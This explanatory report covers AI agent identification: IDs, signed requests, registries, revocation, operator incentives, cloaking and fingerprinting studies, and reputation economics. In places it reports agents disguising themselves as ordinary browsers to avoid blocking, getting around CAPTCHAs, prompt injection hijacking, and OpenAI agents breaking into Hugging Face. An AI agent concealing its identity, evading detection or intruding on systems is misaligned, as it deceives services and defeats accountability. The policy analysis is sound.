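# Incentives for Developers and Operators to Register, Monitor and Revoke AI Agents

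## What does it mean to register, monitor and revoke an AI agent?

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and carries out multi-step tasks, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account, without a person approving each step. Companies and private users have agents write code, answer customers, compare prices and place orders. The law does not treat an agent as a person, so anyone whom an agent harms has to find the human or company behind it, which can be difficult. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the attack was eventually traced to OpenAI. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) expect that later attacks could be harder to attribute, for instance if a malicious operator hides its involvement or an agent with nobody behind it runs on poorly monitored computers.

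Registering an agent means entering it in a register (also called a registry), a maintained list that links agent identifiers to responsible parties and other facts. Monitoring an agent means recording and reviewing what it does while it works. Revoking means withdrawing a credential, permission or register entry before it expires, so that others stop accepting it.

An imaginary agent that shops for running shoes involves several parties. One company trains the model and another builds the agent software around it; both are developers. The operator, called the "deployer" in some sources, is the price-comparison firm that runs the agent and decides what it is for. The customer is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The online shop that receives the agent and decides how to treat it is the relying party. Before the agent contacts the shop, an identity provider may check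 who is behind it and issue a credential, a digitally signed statement that the shop can verify. A certification body may also assess the agent against a published standard. One organisation often fills several of these roles, and a hobbyist who runs an agent at home is both operator and principal.

### What an agent ID contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an ID as a container for an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string of characters. The attributes are information that someone dealing with the agent might want, such as who runs it, which tests it has passed and which incidents have involved it. An aircraft's tail number similarly leads an inspector to that aircraft's maintenance and incident history.

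Chan and colleagues suggest a first version of an identifier with two parts, one for the AI system and one for a particular run of it. The ID would link to the system's documentation, to a database of incidents, and to the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. The links between agents would help when an agent splits a harmful job among sub-agents. In one of their scenarios, a user has an agent direct many sub-agents to make scam calls, and the police follow the links from a single call back to the original agent and its user.

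An attacker might alter an ID in transit, invent one and attribute it to a reputable issuer, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Existing cryptography offers defences against all of these, but not against an issuer who records false information or lets the entry go out of date. For example, Chan and colleagues point out that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.

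### Operator, product and running instance

An ID can point to the operator, to the agent product or to one running instance, and it matters which.

Identifying the operator means finding a legal person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding, in which someone authenticates the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. The name need not be public. In the scheme Hadfield and colleagues describe, the agent carries a pseudonymous identifier, like a number plate, and a third-party register keeps the link to the responsible person. A shop could ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or ask the register for more information, depending on the transaction's risk.

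The product is the combination of model, instructions and tools that an operator offers under one name. Test results should be attached to the product. An instance is one run of the product for one user, roughly one chat session. Two instances of the same product can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, or because an attacker hijacked one by planting commands in a web page it read (a "prompt injection"). A customer who wants a refund needs the operator's name, but a shop that wants to stop one hijacked run without blocking thousands of normal ones needs to identify the instance.

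*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) draws finer distinctions, between the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority a person has delegated to it. It also reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys. When agents share a key, a log of its activity does not show which agent acted.

Copying complicates registration, monitoring and revocation. An operator can clone an agent, split it into versions or merge it with another. Hadfield and colleagues also want a system that can handle agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as those that exist for 20 years. Easy copying also lets one party pose as many, using what are usually called Sybil identities, which that party secretly controls. This tactic predates AI agents. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded the music service Spotify of millions of dollars by generating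 songs and creating fake accounts to stream them.

### Signatures and certificates

Nearly every scheme for identifying agents relies on public-key signatures. The operator's software generates a pair of matching keys, which are long numbers. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The software uses the private key and a message to compute a short string called a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of the private key signed the message, but not who that holder is. A certificate identifies the holder by stating that the public key belongs to a given name, and it is signed by a third party whose key the checker already trusts. Web browsers use certificates to confirm that they have reached the real owner of a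 web address, although that owner may still be a fraudulent shop. A certificate has an expiry date, and its issuer can revoke it sooner, for example after a thief copies the private key.

### Four existing forms

**Signed web requests.** With Web Bot Auth, an agent signs each request it sends to a website and gives the web address where its provider publishes its public keys. That address serves as the identifier. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, had scheduled the finished specification for April 2026. Its working group instead adopted a first draft in September, and the text can still change. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, already verifies these signatures, and a growing number of large web crawlers sign their requests, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*.

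*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft whose editors work at Cloudflare and Google, states that a valid signature does not reveal who operates an agent or whether it is benign. It also states that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another. A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), would add a card on which an agent's provider lists the agent's purpose and expected rate of requests.

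**Company directories.** The card network Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. VentureBeat reported that Visa vets shopping agents and gives each approved agent a signing key. According to Finextra, a shop then checks the agent's signature against Visa's directory of keys and its list of approved agents. The signatures follow the same technical standard as Web Bot Auth, but Visa adds a vetting step in which it can refuse applicants.

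**Blockchain registers.** ERC-8004 is a draft standard for registering agents on Ethereum and related blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single party controls. It provides for three registers, covering agents' identities, client feedback and independent checks on agents' work. Anyone can create an entry without vetting. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains between the launch in January 2026 and 13 May. Only 3% of the entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid description file and at least one declared service. Most of the rest were placeholders.

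Singh (2026) notes in *What is ERC-8004?* that the owner of an entry can also sell it along with its history. Singh adds that the developers withdrew the third register for rework. That register was meant to support checkers who put up a stake, money they lose if they vouch for bad work. An operator could also put up a stake and lose it if its agent misbehaves.

**State registers.** Estonia plans to issue state ID codes for agents. CPO Magazine likens the code to a tracking number, with a log of the permissions each agent has received. The government had set no firm timeline as of June 2026, according to DigiconAsia. China is building registration platforms for agents, and a draft bill in the US Senate would register the companies that provide agents.

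### The shopping agent from launch to retirement

No single scheme yet covers an agent's whole life, so the following account puts together parts of several.

The price-comparison firm first applies to an identity provider, which checks that the firm exists and that somebody there will answer complaints. The provider then enters the agent in a register. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what the entry should hold, including the owner, the operator, the permitted tools, the model, the memory the agent uses, its right to create sub-agents and the thresholds above which a human must approve an action. Finally, the provider issues the credential. The paper favours combining a stable identity record with short-lived, narrow permissions. The shopping agent, for example, might be authorised to spend up to $150 (an illustrative figure) on shoes before Friday.

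When the agent visits a shop, it signs its request. Under Web Bot Auth, the signature includes its creation and expiry times, which Meunier and Major recommend setting no more than 24 hours apart. The interval matters because an agent may sign only the shop's domain name, and an eavesdropper could then reuse the signature for any other request to that shop until it expires. The shop looks up the public key at the address the agent gave, verifies the signature and applies its own policy. Even when the signature is valid, the shop can slow the agent down or turn it away instead of letting it buy.

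Both sides keep logs. Signatures let a shop group every visit in its logs under an identifier it has verified. Without them, it searches the logs for network addresses and for the name a visiting program gives itself, which any impostor can copy.

Suppose that in March the agent starts flooding shops with malformed orders. One shop could block it, but the agent would continue elsewhere. Chan and colleagues describe a similar scenario in which several services report the same ID to the operator, who sees the pattern, investigates and perhaps shuts the agent down. They concede that an operator might not respond.

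The existing tools for revocation are weak. Meunier and Major define no revocation mechanism. The operator can delete the agent's public key from its published list, but shops keep copies of that list. In the draft's example, a copy stays valid for 86,400 seconds, or one day, so a shop that fetched the list just before the deletion could keep accepting the key for that long. Only the operator can change the list, but with a company directory, the company could remove the agent itself.

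Besides misbehaviour, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists the end of a task, a leaked credential and a change of model or instructions as reasons to revoke an agent. If the firm lets its agent read customers' email, the agent can do far more than the identity provider approved, even though its code hasn't changed. The paper calls for new approval in such cases.

Finally, the firm retires the agent, and the register's keeper closes its entry. This is safer than erasing it, since a customer may discover a false charge months later and need to learn who ran the agent.

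The table assigns the costs and benefits of each step on the assumption that the operator pays the identity provider's fees.

| Step | Who acts | Who pays | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Identity provider | Operator, in fees and paperwork | Shops, and anyone the agent might harm |
| Issue of credential | Identity provider | Operator | Operator and shops |
| Signing | Agent | Operator, in engineering and computing | Shops; the operator, where shops reward it |
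| Checking | Shop, or a company that filters its traffic | Shop | Shop |
| Logging | Operator and shop | Each for its own logs | Customers and investigators |
| Complaint | Shop or customer | Complainant, in time; operator, in staff | Other shops |
| Revocation | Operator or identity provider | Operator, in lost business | Other shops and their customers |
| Closing the entry | Register's keeper | Whoever funds the register | Later users of the register |

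### Who pays and who benefits

Relying parties carry some of the burden. The IETF's *WG Action* notice for the Web Bot Auth group acknowledged that new authentication methods can burden both bots and websites. Operators also benefit, because a signature protects an honest firm from impostors and lets shops recognise its agent on the next visit. Yet the operator carries the burden at most steps, while a large share of the benefit goes to shops, their customers and people who will never know that the agent existed. Chan and colleagues asked why a user or operator would present an ID. They answered that governments, service providers and others who deal with agents want IDs and have the means to press for them, but they did not name operators among those who want IDs.

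As an invented example, suppose that registering and monitoring the shopping agent costs its operator $1,000 a year, that recognition by shops brings the operator $300 in extra business, and that everyone else avoids $5,000 in losses. Registration is worth $5,300 in total, but it would leave the operator $700 worse off, so the operator doesn't register. In general, an operator registers voluntarily when its private benefit *b* exceeds its cost *c*, but registration is worth having whenever *b* + *e* exceeds *c*, where *e* is the benefit to everyone else. Operators for whom *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *e* will not register unless somebody pays, rewards or compels them. For a fraudster, *b* is negative because the register would help the police find them, and *e* may be larger than for any honest firm.

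## What does an operator gain or lose by identifying its agents?

At the end of 2025, most of the best-known AI agents came with no public commitment that they would identify themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 of them as of 31 December: 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 agents that work through a browser and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. Each was publicly available, general-purpose, usable without programming and able to work through several steps by itself, and each either drew heavy public interest or came from a large or prominent developer. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, and a second person checked every entry. The companies had four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

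For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six agents give websites a name like an ordinary Chrome browser's and connect from home or local addresses, so their visits look like a person's. Seven publish a stable name and a list of network addresses that a website can check. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The team read documentation and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may identify themselves without their developers having documented it.

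Later sources name agents that sign their requests but do not say how many do. Known Agents' *AI & Bot Traffic Trends* (2025) reported in November 2025 that many agents were adopting Web Bot Auth, the request-signing scheme. That is hard to reconcile with the finding a month later of one signer among 30 leading products, and Known Agents sells a tool that displays signed visits. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* (2026), a vendor's tally from August, lists OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for building and running agents, as signing requests, and Cloudflare, Akamai and the hosting company Vercel as checking signatures. Lumar describes signing as rising but "still niche on the open web".

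*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists Browser Use, Skyvern, Perplexity's Comet and the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser among the agents that do not sign. OpenAI signs for ChatGPT Agent, which runs in its data centres, but not for Atlas, which runs on the customer's own computer. One plausible reason is that an agent on a home computer already looks like its owner to websites, so a signature would mainly draw attention to the agent.

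A signature also may not identify the firm that sent a request. Amazon's AgentCore browser service began with one signing key for all customers, and Cloudflare reports that Amazon intends to give each customer a separate key. With a shared key, a shop can tell that a request came through Amazon's platform but not which firm sent it. Cloudflare warns website owners in its documentation that they may trust an intermediary without trusting everyone who uses it.

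### How websites treat an agent that gives its name

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested in October 2026 how the name an agent gives affects the pages that websites show it. Cloaking means showing one visitor a different page from the one others see at the same address. Their program requested each page 18 times within a minute or two. It called itself Chrome in three requests and used a different identity in each of the other 15, nearly always by changing only the name it gave. The software, network connection and encryption settings stayed the same. Pages can also change by themselves, for instance when an advertisement rotates, so the team used the three Chrome copies to measure that variation and counted only larger differences.

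Starting from the 10,000 most popular domains, they got usable results for 4,705 sites. These are the rates they measured from a university network.

| Name the program gave | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User (fetches pages for users) | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User (fetches pages for users) | 20.3% | 3.4% |
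| ChatGPT-User (fetches pages for users) | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot (search crawler) | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| GPTBot (collects training data) | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot (collects training data) | 27.8% | 4.1% |

Refusal was by far the most common special treatment. Sites rarely altered pages, and did so almost as often for the unknown bot as for AI names. When requests under AI names came from a home connection, somewhat fewer sites refused them (13% to 23%). Cloudflare and Akamai, two companies that filter traffic for websites, handled traffic for 49% of the sites and accounted for 75% of the refusals.

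An operator often can't tell whether a site will refuse its agent by reading the site's robots.txt, a public file that lists the programs the owner wants to stay away. 88% of the refusals of page-fetching agents came from sites whose file did not exclude them. Refusals also affect the user. When Chen and colleagues had six language models answer questions from the refusal notice instead of the real page, the answers nearly always differed from those based on the real page in ways that mattered to the user.

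All of these visitors were impostors, however, and a site has good reason to turn impostors away. The team therefore tested Anthropic's real page-fetching tool, which uses the name Claude-User and connects from network addresses that Anthropic publishes. They asked it to retrieve 180 pages that had refused their imitation. It received 77% of them, which suggests that most of the sites had refused the imitation because it could not prove its identity. The tool itself declined another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out, and the sites blocked only 2%.

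Chen and colleagues conclude that companies that own address ranges lose little by declaring an agent, while everyone else loses a lot. They calculate that between 61% and 69% of the refusals disappear when the same program calls itself Chrome, which gives operators a strong incentive to lie. A small honest operator may lose less than this suggests, because it would give its agent its own name rather than OpenAI's, and sites might refuse it at a rate closer to the unknown bot's 5.7%. That rate varied widely between sites, with 12% of online shops and 32% of the sites behind Akamai refusing the unknown bot. Sites would therefore refuse a small firm's shopping agent more often than its agent for reading software manuals.

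The study is a limited guide to agents that do more than read pages, because its program skipped login pages and shopping carts. Anthropic's tool was the only verified visitor, and the team verified it by its address. The study did not test whether a cryptographic signature would gain the same access.

### What identification can win

An agent that gives its name without proof can read fewer pages, and proving its identity restores most of the lost access. Proof does not give it more access than posing as a browser, because every page in the comparison had already loaded for a visitor calling itself Chrome. An operator whose agent can pass as a browser therefore needs a reason other than page access to identify it.

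Website owners object to some automated visitors much more than to others. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. Training crawlers take a site's content without bringing it a customer, whereas a shopping agent may be about to place an order. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the security firm HUMAN that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, which gives owners more reason to tell the two apart. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* argues that signatures let publishers choose which automated visitors to allow.

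Some website owners already treat agents that fetch pages for users differently from training crawlers. In Chen and colleagues' sample of less popular sites, ranked between 10,000 and one million, about a fifth refused the crawlers, but only 8% to 11% refused the agents. On these sites, an operator gains by making its agent recognisable as one that serves a user.

Identified agents might also face fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles or background checks meant to stop automated visitors. Chan and colleagues suggest letting an agent skip the CAPTCHA if it presents an ID, which the website could use to trace abuse. Today, an agent that fails a CAPTCHA either abandons the task or finds a way around the check, and both cost its operator money.

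Identifying its agents probably benefits an operator most when those agents make payments. A shop that accepts a fraudulent order may lose both the goods and the money, so it has reason to be more careful about who buys from its site than about who reads it. An agent disguised as an ordinary browser cannot use an approval like the one Visa gives to shopping agents. It is still unclear how many extra sales such an approval brings an operator.

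### What identification can cost

An agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Wang and colleagues set up a test website, switched on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI visitors, and sent seven agents to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is in its directory of verified bots, and the researchers think this was probably because Manus identifies itself. The other six finished their tasks, including ChatGPT Agent, so known agents are not always blocked. The test covered only one website and the free tools, but its result makes it harder to persuade operators to register.

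Site owners can also charge agents for access. Of the refusals that Chen and colleagues recorded for AI names, 3.9% were requests for payment, and these came from roughly one site in a hundred. Their method can miss small price differences, and they did not visit shopping carts, so some shops may charge agents higher prices without appearing in the results. They also found one major news publisher that served every AI name a page containing a bank's sponsored text, while people and Google's crawler received the article without it. An agent that relies on such a page may present the advertising to its user as information.

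An operator that identifies its agents would also gradually lose some customers who don't want to be tracked. Chan and colleagues compare an agent's ID to a cookie, the small file that lets advertisers follow a person from site to site. Companies that encounter the same ID repeatedly could pool their records, infer what the user likes, and try to steer the agent towards their products. Even if the ID contains no name, the times and details of the agent's activity may reveal the user. If the operator keeps a database linking IDs to customers, a thief could steal it or a government could demand it.

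An operator that identifies its agents has to generate, publish and replace keys, and answer complaints. Platforms can take over much of this work, as AgentCore does by signing for its customers. Identification also makes the operator easier to find and sue when something goes wrong.

### A decision rule

These gains and losses fit into one inequality. An operator should identify its agent if

*s·v* > *d·w* + *c* + *e*

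On the left, *s* is the share of services (websites, banks and other relying parties) that reward identified agents, and *v* is the operator's yearly gain if every service did. On the right, *d* is the share that penalise identified agents, and *w* is the operator's yearly loss if every service did. The yearly cost of keys, fees and staff is *c*, and *e* is the added liability the operator expects. These amounts are relative to staying anonymous, which counts as zero for now.

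Suppose, using invented figures, that *v* and *w* are both $10,000, a tenth of services penalise identified agents, *c* is $500 and *e* is $1,500. The right-hand side is then $1,000 + $500 + $1,500, or $3,000, so identification pays only if more than 30% of services reward it (*s* > 0.3).

The threshold moves a good deal with the operator's circumstances, as these variations on the example show.

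| Illustrative case | What changes | Share of services that must reward identity |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | Nothing | More than 30% |
| Agent that cannot prove its name | *d* rises to 0.2 | More than 40% |
| Agent with verified identity | *d* falls to 0.05 | More than 25% |
| Agent that makes valuable purchases | *v* rises to $30,000 | More than 10% |
| Agent on a platform that signs with a shared key | *c* and *e* fall to zero | More than 10% |

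The second row uses roughly the refusal rate that Chen and colleagues found for well-known AI names. The last row is a little misleading. The operator loses little by identifying its agent there because the signature names the platform but not the operator, which also makes it less useful to people the agent harms.

The shares should be weighted by the amount of business rather than the number of websites. For a shopping agent, one large retailer that rewards agents for identifying themselves may matter more than thousands of small sites that ignore identity.

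### Why agents and services wait for each other

Services face a similar calculation. Suppose a shop spends $2,000 a year checking agents' identities and giving identified agents better treatment, and would save $8,000 a year in fraud and wasted traffic if every agent identified itself. (These figures are also invented.) The shop saves money overall only if more than a quarter of agents identify themselves.

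Suppose that 10% of services reward identified agents. In the base case, an operator would gain $1,000 by identifying its agent and lose $3,000, so it stays anonymous. If all operators reason this way, the shops that check identities spend $2,000 each and save nothing, and some of them will stop checking. If 40% of services rewarded identified agents, the operator would gain a net $1,000, more agents would identify themselves, and more shops would find checking worthwhile. Either outcome sustains itself once reached, so operators and services can remain stuck with anonymous agents even if nearly all of them would prefer identified ones.

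Some operators can start signing while *s* is still low. A company with millions of users can spread the cost of signing over all of them, and a company whose agents make purchases has more to gain from signing. The early signers, OpenAI and Amazon, fit this pattern.

Intermediaries could lead many services to reward identification at once. If Cloudflare and Akamai began to reward identified agents on every site they protect, *s* in the example could jump from almost nothing to nearly half, well above the threshold. The two companies would then have great influence over which agents can use the web. They already check signatures, but each website's owner still has to decide whether to offer recognised agents something that anonymous ones cannot get, and owners have been slower to do so.

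### Who could break the deadlock

Chan and colleagues describe how governments, services and large firms could encourage operators to give their agents IDs. Governments could require the most consequential services to ask for an ID, for example when an AI system makes a large financial transfer. Services could offer a convenient software connection that is more reliable than clicking through web pages, but only to agents with IDs. Large firms could reduce or avoid dealings with agents that lack IDs, and software that checks IDs automatically could put the same pressure on operators.

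Each approach can be circumvented. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can write their own connection to a popular service and leave out the request for an ID. They suggest restricting the service itself, for example by limiting how many requests an unidentified visitor may send. A person seldom reaches such a limit, but a malfunctioning agent that sends thousands of requests soon does, so the service doesn't have to work out which visitors are agents.

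Rate limits change the decision rule by making anonymity costly. Suppose limits on unidentified agents at every service would cost an operator $10,000 a year. If a fifth of services imposed them, staying anonymous would cost it $2,000 a year. In the base case, the share of services that must reward identity to make identification worthwhile would fall from 30% to 10%. The pressure to identify is uneven, because an agent that compares prices across a whole catalogue would soon hit the limit, while one that buys a single pair of shoes might never reach it.

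Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs in settings where an agent can do the most damage, such as those where it moves money or contacts people. They would still let unidentified agents use services. They worry, among other things, about hobbyists who run agents at home. If an ID is difficult to obtain, these hobbyists must either give up some services or switch to a large company's agent.

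### Browser warnings and the spread of HTTPS

HTTPS, the certificate-based protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, is a precedent for a whole industry adopting a security protocol without a law requiring it. Chan and colleagues note that it became the norm without central enforcement, because people became aware of its security benefits and browser makers, search engines and other organisations pushed for it. Browsers warn visitors when a site's connection is insecure, so the owner of a site without HTTPS risks losing visitors. The owner can end the warnings by installing a certificate, which the service Let's Encrypt made free and automatic.

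Browser makers broke a deadlock much like the one that agents face. They stood between nearly every website and nearly every visitor, so website owners did not have to wait for each visitor to start caring about certificates. Cloudflare and Akamai are in a similar position with agents, though they cover less of the web. The history also favours letting software decide, since Chan and colleagues observe that people sometimes ignore signs that a site is untrustworthy, whereas browsers can reject an invalid certificate for them. Their brief account does not separate the effect of browser warnings from that of search engines or free certificates, so it does not show that warnings alone would have been enough.

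Getting operators to identify their agents is harder than getting websites to install certificates, for two reasons. First, a website lost no visitors by installing a certificate, so *d* in the decision rule was close to zero, whereas an agent that identifies itself may be blocked. Second, a browser can always detect that a site has no valid certificate and warn users about exactly those sites, but a shop that receives an unsigned request claiming to come from Chrome doesn't know whether an agent or a human customer sent it. Unless the shop has some way to tell, it can't penalize anonymous agents without inconveniencing people too.

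### Recognising agents that stay silent

Fingerprinting might close that gap. It means recognising a visitor from technical details and behaviour that the visitor did not offer as identification. Wang and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of each of seven agents, and the visits of 56 students doing the same tasks. The agents were recognisable from small details, such as mouse pointers that jumped straight to a button without crossing the screen. Several agents also pasted text into forms where a person would type.

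A program trained on these habits told the agents from the students, and from one another, almost without error. When it was trained on two of the tasks and tested on the third, its accuracy score (F1, on which 1 is perfect) fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding details of the browser, such as its fonts and screen size, brought the score back above 0.93.

Other teams found much the same with different evidence. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, used network, request and browser data instead of behaviour. They distinguished all six agents they tested from people and from each other, and found that features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to spot. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, identified six types of agent with 100% accuracy in a controlled test. However, their F1 score was only a little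 above 0.6 after a visitor's first three requests, and a shop may have to decide how to treat the visitor before then.

If these methods work outside the laboratory, agents that don't identify themselves could no longer reliably pass for people, and shops could restrict them without troubling customers. Conditions would then be closer to those in which browser warnings worked. But the methods may fail outside the laboratory, because Wang and colleagues' program recognizes only the agents it was trained on, and developers could teach their agents to move a mouse more like a person. Small error rates also matter at scale, since a shop that mistook one in a thousand of its million human visitors for agents would obstruct 1,000 customers.

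Fingerprinting also gives a shop less information than an ID does. The shop can use it to block or slow an agent. It can suggest that a visitor is Skyvern, for example, but not which company is running Skyvern or where to send a complaint.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon went to court over Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to Staufer and colleagues, Amazon objected that Comet did not identify itself as an agent and threatened legal action. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant works "just like a human assistant" and may go where its user may go. Campbell (2026), in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, dates the start of the public dispute to November 2025.

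In March 2026 Amazon won a court order temporarily barring Perplexity's shopping tools from its platform, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer-hacking laws. They reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

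Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). In its latest ruling, on 10 September, the court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues.

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, infers that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. That goes further than the ruling, which concerned a temporary order and Amazon's chances of winning under computer-hacking law. Lifting the order did not oblige Amazon to serve Perplexity's agent, Comet, which Amazon can still try to detect and turn away. For now, though, an operator whose agent shops for a customer without identifying itself has less to fear from hacking law than it did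 in March, and so has less reason to identify the agent.

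## Can reputation keep agents honest when a new identity is cheap?

An operator that wants repeat business has a reason to identify its agent even where no website or court requires it. Customers can look up what the agent did before and give more work to one with a good record, so the operator may keep its agent honest to protect that record. But if registering a new agent takes a minute and costs a dollar, an operator whose agent has cheated customers can drop the old identity and start again with a clean one.

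Online communities faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, cite a study of the auction site eBay in which traders tried hard to collect good comments and, once they had them, to avoid bad ones. They also describe a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved to another group, then another. After a similar deception, a group for parents of premature babies began checking that members really were parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

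### Why honest newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick studied the problem with a game. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each. If one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, a fixed share of the players, *α*, leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but any player can take a new name for free.

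If names were permanent, nearly everyone would cooperate, because the other players could punish a cheat in the next round by cheating it in return, and it would lose more than it had gained. When new names are free, a cheat can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The other players can prevent this only by putting newcomers at a disadvantage. Under the convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established players, who often cheat them in return. A cheat that returns under a new name then loses about as much as it gained by cheating.

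Mistreating newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would rarely spare the genuine ones, because in a large population somebody cheats for fun or presses the wrong key in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick prove that, with many players and occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than dues. The average player gets at most about 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*) points per round, compared with 1 when names are permanent. If players stay for ten rounds on average, they lose about 5% of what they could have earned with permanent names. If they stay for five, they lose about 11%, so the loss is larger in a market where agents come and go quickly.

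On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and a new seller might have to accept lower prices. The operator of a new agent could similarly accept small jobs or low pay until the agent has earned a reputation. An entry fee could replace this trial period, though it would shut out some poorer operators.

The game assumes that everyone sees an accurate history and that every encounter is worth the same. In a market for agents, reviewers can lie, and customers entrust more money to an agent as its record improves.

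### How large a theft a good record can deter

In a made-up example, an agent earns its operator $100 a day, and a new identity costs $1 and attracts no customers for 30 days. An operator that steals from a customer and starts again under a new identity loses $3,000 in income and pays $1. If we ignore that money is worth less the later it arrives, the threat of losing its reputation deters the operator only from thefts below $3,001. Nearly all of that amount comes from the 30-day wait, and raising the price of an identity to $10 would add only $9.

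A stake raises the limit because a thief also forfeits the stake. With a $5,000 stake, a theft has to bring in more than $8,001 to be worthwhile. An honest operator gets the stake back and loses only the use of the money, which is worth $250 a year at 5% interest. A marketplace could reach the same limit without a stake by making newcomers wait 80 days for customers, but every honest newcomer would then lose $8,000 of income.

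| Illustrative arrangement | Deters thefts below | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day wait, $1 fee | $3,001 | $3,001 |
| 80-day wait, $1 fee | $8,001 | $8,001 |
| 30-day wait, $1 fee, $5,000 stake | $8,001 | $3,001, plus $250 a year |
| 30-day wait, $1 fee, but the thief has a spare identity ready | $1 | $3,001 |

In the last row, the operator registers a second agent in advance and lets the second agent's 30-day wait pass while the first one works. The operator then steals under the first identity and carries on under the second, so the theft costs only the $1 for another spare. This works if newcomers only have to wait, but if they have to build up a record, the operator must do real work under the spare identity or fake the record.

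The limits also assume that customers notice every theft. If they noticed only half, the expected loss would halve, and so would the largest theft that the threat deters.

### Why a large reputation can increase the temptation

The example keeps the agent's income fixed. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, let it grow with reputation, which they divide into two parts, each running from 0 to 1. The level, *F*, measures how good the agent's ratings are, and the maturity, *M*, measures how much evidence supports them. An agent with perfect ratings from three customers has a high *F* and a low *M*. Together, *F* and *M* determine *v*, the volume of business customers entrust to the agent. In the paper's numerical examples, *v* is the square root of *F* × *M*, so an agent with perfect ratings and a maturity of 0.25 gets half the maximum business.

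In each period, the operator either stays honest or steals. An honest operator earns a fee *f* on each dollar of business and chooses how much effort to put into quality. More effort costs more now but improves later ratings. An operator that steals (a "one-shot deviation") takes a share *θ* of the money customers have entrusted to it, then pays a reset cost and starts again with almost no reputation. The operator values a dollar next period at *β* dollars today, where *β* is less than 1.

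Honesty pays when the fees the operator expects from continuing are worth more than the stolen money, minus the reset cost, plus whatever it can earn after starting again. The result is easiest to see when reputation changes extremely slowly. An honest operator then earns *f·v* every period, which is worth *f·v*/(1 − *β*) today, while stealing brings in *θ·v* at once. A better reputation raises *v*, and so raises both amounts. Without a stake, the temptation to steal grows with reputation if

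*θ* > *f*/(1 − *β*)

and shrinks if the inequality is reversed.

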